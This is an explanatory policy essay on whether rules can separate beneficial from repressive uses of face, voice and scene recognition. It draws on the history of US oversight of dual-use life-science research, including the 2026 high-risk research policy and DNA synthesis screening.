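# Governing dual-use vision and speech recognition: can rules separate helpful uses from repressive ones?

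## How one recognition model comes to serve opposite ends

Perception models are computer programs that turn images, video or sound into labels, text, matches or descriptions. One of them unlocks a phone when its owner looks at the screen. Others caption a lecture for a deaf student, transcribe a doctor's notes or describe a room to a blind person. With little or no change, the same programs can pick a protester out of a crowd or turn a population's phone calls into searchable text. That makes them dual use: able to serve both beneficial and harmful ends. (Export law uses the phrase more narrowly, for things with both civilian and military ends.)

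Governments and vendors have tried to keep the helpful uses and stop the repressive ones through rules on use, export rules, and licences that customers must hold before deploying a system. Life scientists have faced a similar problem for longer. They call the hardest cases dual use research of concern (DURC), meaning legitimate research whose results someone could directly misapply to cause serious harm, and oversight of it is the best developed system of its kind. Whether anything comparable can work for cameras and microphones depends partly on how much helpful and repressive recognition systems have in common technically.

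### From a photograph to a match

Face recognition starts with a camera frame of perhaps two million pixel values. A detector finds each face and marks five landmarks on it, usually the eyes, the tip of the nose and the corners of the mouth. The software then rotates and scales the face until those points fall in standard positions in a small square image, commonly 112 pixels on a side. A neural network converts this image into an embedding, a list of numbers, often 512, that represents a face or voice so that two samples can be compared. *Frankenstein in the Pipeline* (Da Hora, 2026) traces this process from the full frame to one similarity score and a yes-or-no decision.

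Many systems compare faces by computing the cosine similarity, S = (x · y) / (‖x‖ ‖y‖), where x is the embedding of the new face and y is the embedding of a face on file. S approaches 1 as the two lists of numbers, treated as vectors, come closer to pointing in the same direction. If S exceeds a threshold, the software reports a match.

Embeddings are useful because engineers train the network to place photographs of the same person close together and photographs of different people further apart. FaceNet, an influential early system, learned from sets of three photographs, two of one person and one of somebody else. Training penalised the network unless the matching pair lay closer together than the mismatched pair by a set margin. ArcFace, a later method, scales every embedding to the same length and builds a margin into the angle between different people's embeddings. Neither method limits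 the network to the people in its training data. It can compare two faces it was never trained on, so a customer can load any set of photographs and begin searching.

Systems use these comparisons for two tasks. Verification checks one person against one record, as when a phone checks that its user is its owner. Identification searches for a person in a database of known faces or voices, called the gallery. *State of the Art in Biometrics*, a 2024 tutorial by Grother, Ngan and Watson from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), shows the same embedding step at the centre of both tasks. NIST's test results also show the tasks improving together. For Rank One Computing, a Denver company, the share of genuine pairs that verification wrongly rejected fell from 28% in 2017 to under 0.2% in 2023. Its miss rate in searches of a 1.6-million-person gallery fell from 31% to under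 0.3% between 2018 and 2023. The improvements that make phone locks more dependable are therefore largely the same ones that make watchlists more dependable.

The threshold depends more on the customer than on the model. A low setting catches more true matches but also raises the false match rate, the share of comparisons between different people that the system wrongly calls a match. The National Physical Laboratory, a British institution, tested a commercial algorithm in *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026). With 18,000 images on the watchlist, it judged the algorithm equitable between demographic groups at a threshold of 55 but not at 50, because at 50 false alerts differed significantly between groups and exceeded one in a thousand for the worst-affected group.

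Two systems show how opposite uses can share the same components. *Drishti AI-Event Guardian* (2026) describes a tool for finding people who go missing at mass gatherings. The tool locates facial landmarks with RetinaFace, computes 512-number embeddings with ArcFace and compares them by cosine similarity. *City Sentinel* (2026), a framework for city surveillance, also uses RetinaFace, ArcFace and cosine similarity.

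City Sentinel and Drishti use the recognition model differently. City Sentinel's operators enrol the people they want to find, and the software checks faces on live camera feeds against that list. Drishti stores embeddings of the faces its cameras have picked up, then searches them for a match to a photograph of the missing person. When it finds one, it sends the person's picture, with a place and a time, to every app user inside the event's boundary. So the benign system is the one that keeps a searchable record of the crowd, and it would process a photograph of a woman hiding from a violent husband exactly as it processes one of a lost child. Drishti's designers report that 93% of its matches were right, but they tested it on only 200 pairs of images, too few to show much about its accuracy when searching the 50,000 faces the store can hold.

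### Words, voices and scenes

Speech recognition starts from a spectrogram, a plot of a sound's energy at each frequency over time. A neural network called an encoder converts the spectrogram into a sequence of internal representations, and a decoder turns those into text. Training is difficult because transcripts rarely mark where each letter begins in the recording. *Automatic Speech Recognition in the Modern Era* (Tabrej, Deb and colleagues, 2025) describes the main solutions. One assigns a letter or a blank to every slice of sound, then merges repeats and deletes blanks, so that CC-A-TT becomes CAT. Another writes the text piece by piece, using the parts of the recording most relevant to each piece.

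OpenAI trained its speech model Whisper on 680,000 hours of internet audio with transcripts of uneven quality, and the model copes with many accents and noisy recordings without further training. *LLM can Read Spectrogram* (2026) removes the separate encoder and gives almost raw spectrogram features to a general language model, which writes the transcript. Transcription then becomes one ability of a general-purpose model, which makes it harder to identify a "transcription model" to regulate.

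Speech recognition captions video for deaf viewers and takes dictation from doctors. An intelligence service can run the same program on intercepted calls, and an analyst can then search the text of millions of conversations for a name without listening to any of them. Unlike face identification, transcription needs no gallery of known people and no match threshold. Captioning and eavesdropping differ only in where the audio comes from and who reads the text.

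Speaker recognition identifies who is talking and works much like face recognition. *Using the enrollment gallery as evidence* (2026) builds on a design in which each known speaker contributes 12 to 60 seconds of speech, from which the software computes embeddings for the gallery. The software then cuts a new recording into single-speaker segments and scores each one against everyone enrolled. A separate verification model checks the best candidate, and a single threshold, the same for all speakers, determines whether the software accepts the match. *Spectrogram features for audio and speech analysis* (2026) lists banking and phone unlocking among the uses of voice verification. If the gallery contains dissidents instead of bank customers, similar software can flag their voices on a tapped line.

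This pairing of uses is older than digital computing. Bell Telephone Laboratories introduced the sound spectrograph to the public in the 1940s as a pronunciation aid and a way to make speech visible to deaf people. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recount in *The Voiceprint Fallacy* that during the war the laboratory's researchers had secretly studied whether spectrograms could identify speakers in intercepted enemy radio. A classified 1944 report by C.H.G. Gray and G.A. Kopp proposed keeping reference files of known enemy speakers, in effect a gallery, against which analysts would compare new intercepts. The surviving records do not show that anyone tested the procedure successfully or used it in operations.

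Yang and colleagues argue more broadly that a voice is unlike a fingerprint because it changes with mood, age, microphone and deliberate disguise. Voice embeddings also carry traces of the recording conditions, so a system that does very well on a benchmark can do much worse on other kinds of recordings. Lawrence Kersta, who popularised the "voiceprint" in 1962, reported 99.65% correct identifications, but in closed-set experiments, where the right speaker is always among the candidates. Such experiments cannot reveal how often a system matches a stranger to somebody on file, which is the error that matters most in surveillance.

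Vision-language models are the newest of these tools. They take images or video and a request in ordinary words, and reply in text. Jay Stanley, a policy analyst at the American Civil Liberties Union, contrasts them with earlier video software, which could detect only the objects its makers had trained it to detect. A vision-language model can find a zebra without having seen a picture of one, because it has learned from text that a zebra looks like a horse with stripes. A blind person can ask such a model what is on the kitchen table.

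Stanley's sample instructions for a camera include "text me if the dog jumps on the couch" and "alert me if a Black man enters the neighborhood". With older software, a vendor could leave a repressive function out of the product. Now the user can create one by typing a sentence, and the analysis cost only about ten cents per hour of video when Stanley wrote. Early products were erratic, but Stanley expects trouble whether or not they improve, because unreliable models lead to false accusations and reliable ones make it possible to scrutinise people in far more places.

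### The parts of a surveillance system

A recognition system has five parts. The model needs a sensor to supply images or sound and, for identification, a gallery to search. A network carries data between them and sends the result to somebody who can act on it. The fifth part is legal authority, meaning the law, consent or official power under which the operator collects the data and acts on a match. The table compares phone unlocking, as Apple's *About Face ID advanced technology* describes it, with a live watchlist search that the Court of Appeal of England and Wales examined in *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020).

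| Part | Unlocking a phone | Live police watchlist search |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor | Depth and infrared camera, pointed at whoever holds the phone | Cameras on police vehicles, poles or posts, filming everyone who passes |
| Model | Converts a face to numbers and scores similarity | Converts a face to numbers and scores similarity |
| Gallery | The owner's face, encrypted | 400 to 800 people, mainly from custody photographs |
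| Network | None needed; a match opens the phone | Live feeds to an operator, who can alert officers nearby |
| Legal authority | The owner's choice | Police powers, data protection law, a camera code and the force's own policies |

Only the model row is the same in both columns. The two products do not contain the same network, since Apple built its own around a depth camera and the South Wales force licensed its software from NEC. But some vendors do sell one product for both kinds of use. Mark Bromley and Giovanna Maletta, of the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, report in *The Militarization of Technology* (2025) that Herta markets a single crowd-recognition package to police, shops, sports venues and public transport. Corsight AI, which made the algorithm in the British test, supplies banks and retailers, and the Israeli military has reportedly used its technology in Gaza.

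The South Wales case also shows that watchlists can serve opposite ends at once. The force's lists included people wanted on warrants, missing persons, vulnerable persons, and people "simply of possible interest" to the police for intelligence purposes. The same cameras and software searched for all of them, and the reason a person was listed determined whether the search served to protect or to track them. According to the Court of Appeal's press summary, the force's use of the system lacked a proper basis in law because no clear guidance governed where officers could use it or whom they could put on a watchlist.

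A search can wrongly match only people whose photos are in the gallery, so the choice of whom to include also affects who can be misidentified. The National Academies' *Facial Recognition Technology* (2024) points out that heavier policing of some groups puts more of their members into police galleries, and that American mugshots can stay there after prosecutors drop a case or a court acquits.

### What scale does to a small error

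To see why the parts surrounding a face model matter so much, suppose the model has a false match rate of one in a million.

A phone compares a stranger with only one record per attempt, so a stranger gets in about once in a million tries. According to Apple's *Optic ID, Face ID, Touch ID, passcodes, and passwords*, the chance that a random person could open someone's phone with Face ID is under one in a million, though higher for twins, similar-looking siblings and children under 13, and the phone requires a passcode after five failed attempts.

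When the same model runs behind a street camera, it compares each person who walks past with everyone on a watchlist. If 100,000 people walk past and the watchlist holds 10,000, the software makes one billion comparisons. At a false match rate of one per million, about 1,000 of those comparisons give a false alert. In general, the expected number of false alerts is P × N × f, where P is the number of people scanned, N is the size of the watchlist and f is the false match rate. The operator chooses P and N, and in this example those choices raise the expected number of errors from one millionth, for a single comparison, to 1,000 without any change to the model.

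The share of correct alerts also depends on how many wanted people are in the crowd. If 50 of the 100,000 are on the list and the system catches 45 of them, the operator receives about 1,045 alerts, and only about 4% are correct. If the gallery were a register of 50 million citizens, each passer-by would match 50 strangers on average, and the alerts would be useless.

A good modern algorithm does much better than the example assumes. In the National Physical Laboratory's test, one passer-by in 5,700 set off a false alert against 18,000 images and one in 57,000 against 1,800, while the system still caught 89% of the people it should have. That is about one false match per 100 million comparisons, which would cut the thousand false alerts in the example to about ten. The estimate rests on very few events, because the laboratory tested against 180,000 images, saw false alerts for only three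 of its 401 volunteers at that threshold, and scaled the rate down in proportion to the smaller lists.

Multiplying an average false match rate by the size of the gallery does not always predict how many false alarms a search will produce. Grother and colleagues report that false match rates can differ a thousandfold between demographic groups and are generally higher for women, the elderly, and people of African and Asian origin, so an average of one in a million can hide a far higher rate for some. They also note that some search algorithms hold the false alarm rate steady as the gallery grows. Usually, though, a larger gallery is more likely to contain a strong lookalike. *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* (2026) reviews work by Pangelinan and colleagues, who found that enlarging a gallery raises the highest scores among wrong people and barely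 changes the right person's scores.

Investigators sometimes search for a face with no similarity threshold. In this mode, which NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019) calls investigation, the software returns its closest candidates, however weak the resemblance, for a person to review. If the culprit is not in the database, every candidate is wrong. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counts at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States linked to face misidentification as of March 2026.

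These calculations concern mistakes, but a correct match can also do harm. Every improvement that spares innocent travellers a false alert also helps a government identify who attended a demonstration. Da Hora goes further, arguing that the harm lies in treating a numerical stand-in as a person's identity, so better accuracy cannot fix it and societies should refuse the method. Her objection is strongest where an institution decides someone's rights by the score. A phone's owner who fails to match can type a passcode, but a person stopped at a checkpoint may have no alternative.

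### Where a model runs, and where a rule can reach it

How a customer obtains a model determines who can still block its use. A hosted model runs on its vendor's servers, so the vendor can refuse a customer or cut one off. An open-weight model, such as OpenAI's Whisper, has trained parameters that anyone can download, run and alter. An on-device model runs on a phone, camera or laptop without contacting its maker's servers. These categories can overlap, since anyone may install an open-weight model on a laptop or offer it as a hosted service. Face ID also runs on the device, but Apple does not publish its parameters.

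The available controls act at different points along the way from developer to deployment.

A use-based control is a law or rule that forbids or sets conditions on what people do with a system, whatever model it contains. It applies when the system is used, for instance by limiting who may be added to a gallery or what an operator may do about an alert.

Export controls require government permission before listed items are sent abroad. Catch-all controls extend this requirement to unlisted items because of their intended end use or end user. Recognition software can be exported as a download.

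Deployment licensing controls access by requiring customers to get permission from a vendor or regulator before using a system for a given purpose. It is easiest to enforce for a hosted model, because the vendor can cut off one customer without affecting the others. The vendor cannot cut off someone who has downloaded the weights.

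## The policy record: how life-science oversight of dual-use research works

Nobody can recall a published experiment or a downloaded model. The American system for overseeing dual-use biology therefore acts mainly before an experiment starts, when a scientist applies for public money. Officials developed this approach over two decades, mostly in response to scares.

### From the Fink report to the bird flu papers

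After someone mailed letters containing anthrax to American politicians and newsrooms in 2001, biologists had reason to fear that the government would restrict their work unless they regulated it themselves. The US National Research Council offered a plan in *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism* (2004), usually called the Fink report after the committee's chair, the geneticist Gerald Fink. It named seven classes of "experiments of concern" that should be reviewed before they began: those that would defeat a vaccine, make a microbe resist useful drugs, make it more virulent, help it spread, widen the range of species it infects, hide it from diagnostic tests, or help someone turn it into a weapon.

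The committee proposed that the biosafety committees universities already had for genetic engineering review these experiments first, and that scientists and journals, rather than a censor, decide what to publish. It also wanted an expert board to advise the government, which created the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity in 2004. The board later drafted the definition of dual use research of concern that went into federal policy, but for years nobody had to submit anything to it.

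In late 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, had papers under review at *Science* and *Nature*. Both teams had made versions of H5N1 that could pass between mammals. H5N1 is a bird flu that rarely infects people but has killed about half of those known to have caught it. The advisory board recommended that the journals print the conclusions and leave out the details that would let others repeat the work. The advice was not binding, and officials had no way to pass the missing details to the flu researchers and health agencies who could use them. A World Health Organization meeting in February 2012 favoured publishing in full. In March the board looked at revised manuscripts and reversed itself, unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's. Both papers were in print by the end of June.

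Flu researchers had meanwhile voluntarily stopped this work. They resumed in January 2013, and Yandell reports in *Regulating Dangerous Research* that the US government issued new rules for research on such pathogens the next month.

The Dutch government instead treated the manuscript as a possible export. It told Fouchier he needed a licence under European dual-use rules to send the paper to a journal abroad. He applied under protest and received one in April 2012. A Dutch court upheld the requirement in 2013. An appeal court set that judgment aside in 2015 but did not settle whether a scientific paper can need an export licence.

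### Lists, pauses and audits

The first US policy on dual use research of concern appeared in March 2012, the same week the board changed its mind. Funding agencies had to search their own portfolios for projects combining one of 15 listed agents and toxins with one of seven listed effects, most of them drawn from the Fink classes. A 2014 policy, in force from September 2015, extended the duty to universities and other research institutions. A scientist working with a listed agent had to tell a review panel at the institution. If the panel found research of concern, the institution had to agree on a plan with the funder to reduce the risk.

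Before that policy took effect, accidents with anthrax and flu samples at federal laboratories prompted the White House to take the blunter step of pausing funding. The pause, announced in October 2014, covered "gain-of-function" research on influenza and the coronaviruses SARS and MERS. Such research gives a microbe new or stronger abilities. The pause affected 21 projects. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of American medical research, let ten of them resume. The other eleven, eight on flu and three on MERS, stayed paused until December 2017.

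The pause ended when the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), NIH's parent department, adopted a framework for research that might make pathogens more capable of causing a pandemic. Under it, NIH referred the most worrying proposals to a department panel, which weighed risks against benefits and advised on funding. Klotz and Koblentz, two arms-control specialists, thought the principles were reasonable but wanted a stronger review process.

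By January 2023, the panel had reviewed only three projects, out of the tens of thousands of grants that NIH supports. Two sets of government auditors reported that month, and their findings suggest that the number was low at least partly because of the referral step, which NIH controlled while also funding the research. Research that warranted review may also have been rare.

The Government Accountability Office, which audits for Congress, concluded that the framework gave funding agencies no standard for when they could "reasonably anticipate" that a project would create an enhanced pathogen, so staff could fail to refer projects that the panel should have reviewed. The HHS inspector general examined about $8 million in NIH awards to EcoHealth Alliance, a New York non-profit that had passed some of the money to the Wuhan Institute of Virology. NIH had decided that the framework did not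 cover the coronavirus work, and had instead told EcoHealth to report certain results promptly. The auditors found that NIH and EcoHealth monitored the awards poorly, and that EcoHealth had submitted one progress report nearly two years late. HHS barred EcoHealth from federal funding for five years in January 2025.

Covid also undermined the idea of reviewing only the deadliest pathogens, since it kills a small share of those it infects and still did enormous damage. The advisory board's draft proposals therefore extended review beyond pathogens with a high fatality rate, Zimmer and Mueller (2022) reported in the *New York Times*. The government responded in May 2024 with a policy that merged the 2012, 2014 and 2017 rules. One tier covered dual use research of concern, with a longer list of agents and nine effects. Another covered pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential, which needed review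 by a federal department as well as the institution. The policy was wider than the old rules but narrower than an earlier proposal that had alarmed many scientists, according to a *Science* report in the University of Nebraska Medical Center's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024).

Zimmer and Mueller (2024) reported that Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who had pressed for tighter rules since the bird flu dispute, gave the merged policy an A minus. He found it clearer than its predecessors but regretted that the public would not get detailed information about the risky projects.

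The policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. On 5 May President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which gave officials 120 days to revise or replace it and told agencies to suspend funding for work that might count as dangerous gain-of-function research. The replacement policy came out more than ten months after that deadline.

### The July 2026 policy

The new rules in the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) restrict two categories of work, dangerous gain-of-function research and international research of concern. The policy is dated 20 July, and the White House released it on 28 July.

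Dangerous gain-of-function research is work with a biological agent that aims at, achieves or runs a substantial risk of at least one of seven outcomes:

- making the agent more harmful (which covers creating "mirror" organisms, built from mirror images of life's usual molecules);
- weakening useful immunity to it, or a vaccine against it;
- making it resist drugs or other protective measures, or escape detection;
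- making it hardier, more contagious or easier to disperse;
- changing which species or tissues it can infect;
- making people, animals or plants more vulnerable to it;
- producing an agent that has died out or that health authorities have eradicated.

The work must have an outcome on the list and also be capable of causing "significant negative societal consequences", such as an outbreak that overwhelms hospitals or trade losses in an important farm commodity. The definition includes information hazards, so the harm can come from what readers would learn from a paper.

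The seven outcomes are nearly the same as the seven effects in the 2012 policy. Under that policy, a project that fitted the description got a plan for reducing its risks, whereas now it gets no federal money. The 2012 policy also made an exception for work on immunity that had a clinical or agricultural justification. The new definition drops that exception, and under a footnote, officials are to weigh the benefits of research that contributes to medical countermeasures. The ban is therefore absolute for anything that meets the definition, but deciding what meets it involves weighing risks and benefits.

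The agent no longer has to appear on a list either. *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026), written for a federation of biology societies, describes a shift from a limited list of regulated pathogens to the potential consequences of the research. Any microorganism, toxin or component of one can count if it is capable of harming living things, damaging supplies such as food and water, or degrading natural resources. The argument for dropping the list is that it cannot name a virus nobody has discovered. But a scientist can check a list in a minute, while two competent scientists may disagree about whether a project could have serious consequences for society.

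| Policy | What brings a project under review | What happens to it |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 and 2014 | One of 15 agents, plus one of seven effects | Funder and institution agree a plan to reduce risk |
| 2017 | Likely to yield an enhanced potential pandemic pathogen | HHS panel advises the funder |
| 2024 | Longer agent list plus one of nine effects, or enhanced pandemic potential | Institution reviews; a federal department also reviews the pandemic cases |
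| 2026 | Any harmful agent, one of seven outcomes, and serious consequences for society | No federal funding; borderline work goes to one federal review body |

Borderline work is labeled "potential" dangerous gain-of-function research. The label applies when experts would see a non-trivial likelihood of one of the outcomes, and agencies may fund the work after a review body concludes that it falls outside the banned class. The text is inconsistent, because it allows potential gain-of-function research after review but also defines the required risk plan as "not a plan on how to allow for" such research.

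International research of concern covers two kinds of research done abroad. The first is life-science research in a "country of concern", or elsewhere abroad by an institution or person on a government list, which agencies may not fund. The second is research in other countries with inadequate oversight that could reasonably threaten health, safety or security. It may go ahead only after the funder has assessed the threat and the institution's ability to manage it.

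Scientists make most of the early decisions. The principal investigator, who leads the project, attests in writing whether it meets either gain-of-function definition. An official at the institution certifies the application under penalty of law. The funding agency checks the attestations, looks for projects that applicants missed, and sends borderline cases to the independent third-party review body, which serves the whole government. The body's members cover fields from microbiology to law enforcement and must have no conflicts of interest. They must also publish an annual report on their recommendations, which partly answers Lipsitch's complaint about the 2024 policy. The body's independence is limited, because the agencies that fund the research set it up and it can only make recommendations to them.

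The penalties are heavier than before. After a violation, an institution can lose its current federal funding and be ineligible for more life-science funding for up to five years, and officials may hold the whole institution responsible for one researcher's breach. Award terms must also make compliance material to the government's decision to pay. This allows claims under the False Claims Act, a fraud law that lets the government recover triple damages and whistleblowers sue for a share.

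The policy mostly exempts work done entirely on a computer. It does not ban computational biology, including AI models that design biological agents, unless the work involves a listed foreign party, but the full rules apply once a funding proposal includes plans to make the result. Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that the White House will instead convene a group of agencies to monitor the field.

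### One application, step by step

Suppose a microbiologist at a state university wants NIH money to study why some tuberculosis patients stop responding to a standard drug. She has partners at a hospital in South Africa.

Before applying, a researcher must state in writing whether her project is dangerous gain-of-function research, potential dangerous gain-of-function research or neither. If she plans only to analyse patients' records and test results, she can reasonably answer "neither". The federal review body may still audit her answer, since it can check up to a quarter of all negative attestations each year.

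If her experiments might make the bacteria harder to treat, even as a by-product, they fall under the third outcome on the list. She takes the project to her university's review entity, a panel of at least five people with relevant expertise and no stake in the research. She and the panel write a first analysis of the risks and benefits, which she submits with the application.

Most applications fail on ordinary scientific grounds. If hers passes scientific review and NIH is considering it for funding, she and the panel prepare a full assessment and a plan for changing the experiments to keep them out of the banned category. The review body should respond within 90 days where practicable, though emergencies and national security projects can get an answer within 30. NIH must separately judge whether the South African hospital meets American safety and security standards. A partner laboratory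 in China would disqualify the application, since the executive order names China as an example of a country of concern.

After the award, the researcher follows the plan, and the university panel checks the plan at least once a year. If a result may meet the definition of banned research, she must stop at once and notify the university and NIH within 24 hours. Failing to recognise such a result can also lead to penalties.

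All this is slow, and no deadline limits the university's panel or NIH's own deliberations. A cautious scientist might well study something else.

### Waiting for the guidance

She could not complete these steps yet. The policy sets deadlines of 18 October 2026 for the review body, 17 November for the agencies' guidance and the list of foreign entities, and 16 January 2027 for the university panels. The guidance deadline is uncertain because one passage gives agencies 120 days to write it and another gives them 180.

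Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of rule changes for its researchers, includes items up to 16 November, the day before the NIH guidance was due. It still had the policy on its watchlist and recorded no NIH guidance. NIH had told grantees in *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) that projects already suspended would stay paused until both its guidance and the review body existed.

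Officials paused 40 such projects in 2025, nearly twice as many as in 2014, according to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese report on the dispute. About half involve tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. Officials also halted antibody studies with no direct link to a pathogen. These pauses are the best available evidence for the complaint that the definition is too broad. They are not conclusive, because agencies chose the projects under the executive order, before the policy was written, and the review body could release many of them.

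In *Science*'s report on the new policy, excerpted in SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*, even Lipsitch, who has wanted stricter rules all along, said officials could implement it in ways ranging "from too permissive to too restrictive". Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist at Johns Hopkins, was harsher, telling *Science* she thought the policy was meant to chill infectious-disease research.

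Other critics worry about what researchers will no longer learn. The American Society for Microbiology argues that the policy will hinder the response to future outbreaks. Its strategy chief, Allen Segal, told CIDRAP that the country should invest in safer facilities and training instead of risking a ban on useful work (*Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*). In Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026), Brenna Doran, an infection-prevention consultant, asked what gap another committee would fill and who would choose its members.

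ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, a summary from the health department's preparedness office, defends the policy as one clear standard that replaces several complex and subjective ones. It also stresses that the rules leave basic research and the development of medical countermeasures alone. In NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the NIH director called the policy the first explicit prohibition on research that could endanger American lives.

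A single policy with a public review body is easier to follow than four overlapping ones, but it is harder to call the policy clear when its central test is whether a project could have significant consequences for society. Evidence may never settle the argument over preparedness, since nobody can observe whether a ban prevented a pandemic or delayed a vaccine.

### Four levers, and what escapes them

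Grant conditions can apply to any agent and any experiment, but they bind only people who want government funding. Under the 2026 policy, a university that receives federal life-science funds must also look for potential or actual dangerous gain-of-function projects in its privately funded work and report them to its main federal funder every year, though it does not have to stop them. A company or private institute that takes no federal money is only "strongly encouraged" to set up similar oversight, with a warning that neglect may count against it if it later applies for federal funding. According to the policy, ending such research altogether would require new legislation.

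The Federal Select Agent Program covers private companies as well as universities, whether or not they receive grants. American law requires anyone who holds one of several dozen listed pathogens or toxins to register with the program, which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the Department of Agriculture run together. The FBI vets the people with access, inspectors visit, and unregistered possession can be a crime. But the program mainly regulates who holds dangerous material and how securely, and it does not cover unlisted agents.

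Some countries license the laboratory itself, but the United States has no general federal licence for laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens. In 2009 the Government Accountability Office reported that no federal agency knew how many high-containment laboratories the country had. In December 2022 a code enforcement officer in Reedley, California, noticed a garden hose coming out of a supposedly empty warehouse and found an unlicensed private laboratory inside. It belonged to a company that sold medical test kits, and it contained samples labelled as infectious agents.

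The newest point of oversight is the purchase of DNA, because manufacturers can check what scientists order. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces the practice to 2002, when researchers built poliovirus from synthetic DNA. Companies began screening orders voluntarily in the following decade, and a 2024 federal framework required research grant recipients to use suppliers that screen. Voluntary checks had not worked well. In 2024, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reported that 36 of 38 suppliers had filled test orders that proper screening should have stopped.

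On 5 November 2026 the White House replaced the framework with a stricter policy. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security non-profit, describes the rules. Federally funded scientists may buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that print it, only from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the "letters" of DNA), verify their customers and keep records for at least eight years. NIST, the agency that tests face recognition algorithms, will verify the screening tools and test them by trying to get around them. A benchtop machine must refuse any job that a verified screener has not authorised, apart from limited offline use under conditions that NIST has verified. NIH grantees must comply by 13 July 2027 for DNA and 11 October 2027 for the machines.

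This obligation also applies only to people who take federal research money. Privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals can buy from a supplier that screens nothing, and a supplier with only private customers has little reason to pay for screening. Two bills in Congress, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, could close this gap, and the initiative wants lawmakers to combine them into a law covering every supplier. Large American synthesis companies support legislation for the whole market because firms that screen carefully now compete with firms that don't. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, expects the need for access to the American market to spread screening abroad without a treaty, but warns that industry could capture the regulator.

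### Other countries

Canada's system comes closest to filling the American gap. Under its Human Pathogens and Toxins Act, most of which took effect in 2015, anyone who works with pathogens above the lowest risk group needs a federal licence or must work under someone else's. Licence holders doing research must also have a plan for identifying dual-use risks. Because these rules depend on the organism rather than the source of funding, they also cover companies that have never applied for a grant.

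Britain has no law aimed specifically at dual-use research. Safety and counter-terrorism law governs laboratories and dangerous pathogens, and the main research funders ask applicants and reviewers to flag possible misuse. In Germany, local ethics committees advise researchers on security-relevant projects. The German Ethics Council recommended binding legislation in 2014, but the country has kept the voluntary model, in part because its constitution protects freedom of research. By contrast, China's Biosecurity Law, in force since April 2021, sorts biotechnology research by risk and requires institutions to obtain approval for, or register, high- and medium-risk work.

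The 2021 Global Health Security Index, which assessed 195 countries, found that 94% had no national oversight of dual-use research.

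## Theory: what carries over from biology, and whether uses can be separated at all

Life-science oversight depends on reviewers picking out a few dangerous projects from thousands of harmless ones, while the rest of biology carries on as before. *Dual Use Concerns of Generative AI and Large Language Models* (Grinbaum and Adomaitis, 2023) proposes sorting AI research the same way. The paper is about large language models, the programs behind chatbots, which learn from vast amounts of text to produce more of it.

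They first suggest narrowing the term "dual use" to technology with a demonstrable potential for large-scale harm. The mere possibility of misuse is too weak a test, since nobody blames the maker of a kitchen knife for a stabbing. They then adapt for software the seven effects that American biosecurity advisers listed in 2007. The table compares their version with what the same criteria would cover in a face matcher and a speech transcriber, two cases they do not discuss.

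| Biology: work that… | Language models | Face matcher | Speech transcriber |
|---|---|---|---|
| makes an agent more harmful | Helps with disinformation, deepfakes or cyberattacks | Makes fewer errors, so a watchlist works better | Makes fewer errors, so tapped calls are easier to search |
| defeats immunity or a vaccine | Outpaces fact-checking and watermarks | Recognises people wearing masks | Copes with noise that would hide a conversation |
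| resists treatment or evades detection | Behaves in ways that are hard to predict or detect | Works from ordinary footage, so the subject notices nothing | Works from copied audio, so the speaker notices nothing |
| helps an agent spread | Disguises malicious code and produces text faster than people can check it | Shrinks to fit inside a camera | Shrinks to fit on a phone |
| lets it infect new hosts | Costs so little that many more people can misuse it | Works on groups it used to misread | Learns a minority language |
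| makes hosts more vulnerable | Leads people to rely on it | Accustoms people to showing machines their faces | Accustoms people to having their meetings recorded |
| creates a new agent | Gives rise to new kinds of harm | Can search for people it never saw in training | Turns talk that used to vanish into a lasting record |

Both recognition models meet nearly every criterion, but so does ordinary progress in the field. Selinger and Hartzog (2020) recount in *The Case for Banning Law Enforcement from Using Facial Recognition Technology* that when people put on masks in 2020, facial recognition error rates rose to between 5% and 50%, and companies rushed to adapt. A model that can recognize masked faces lets a nurse unlock her phone on the ward and the police identify a masked demonstrator.

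Grinbaum and Adomaitis read the "new hosts" criterion as the range of people able to misuse a model, whereas biologists mean the range of victims. In the biologists' sense, the criterion would flag research that reduces recognition errors on women and darker-skinned people. That research would spare some of them a wrongful arrest, but it could also let a system track them more reliably.

Reviewers can use these criteria to sort biology experiments because most experiments meet none of them. In recognition research, they would have to rely almost entirely on the test of large-scale harm, which face matching easily meets. China has used face and voice recognition in its persecution of the Uyghurs, which a UN report said might amount to crimes against humanity. But that harm also required cameras, reference databases and police, and a reviewer looking at one research project would see a component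 that many other laboratories could supply.

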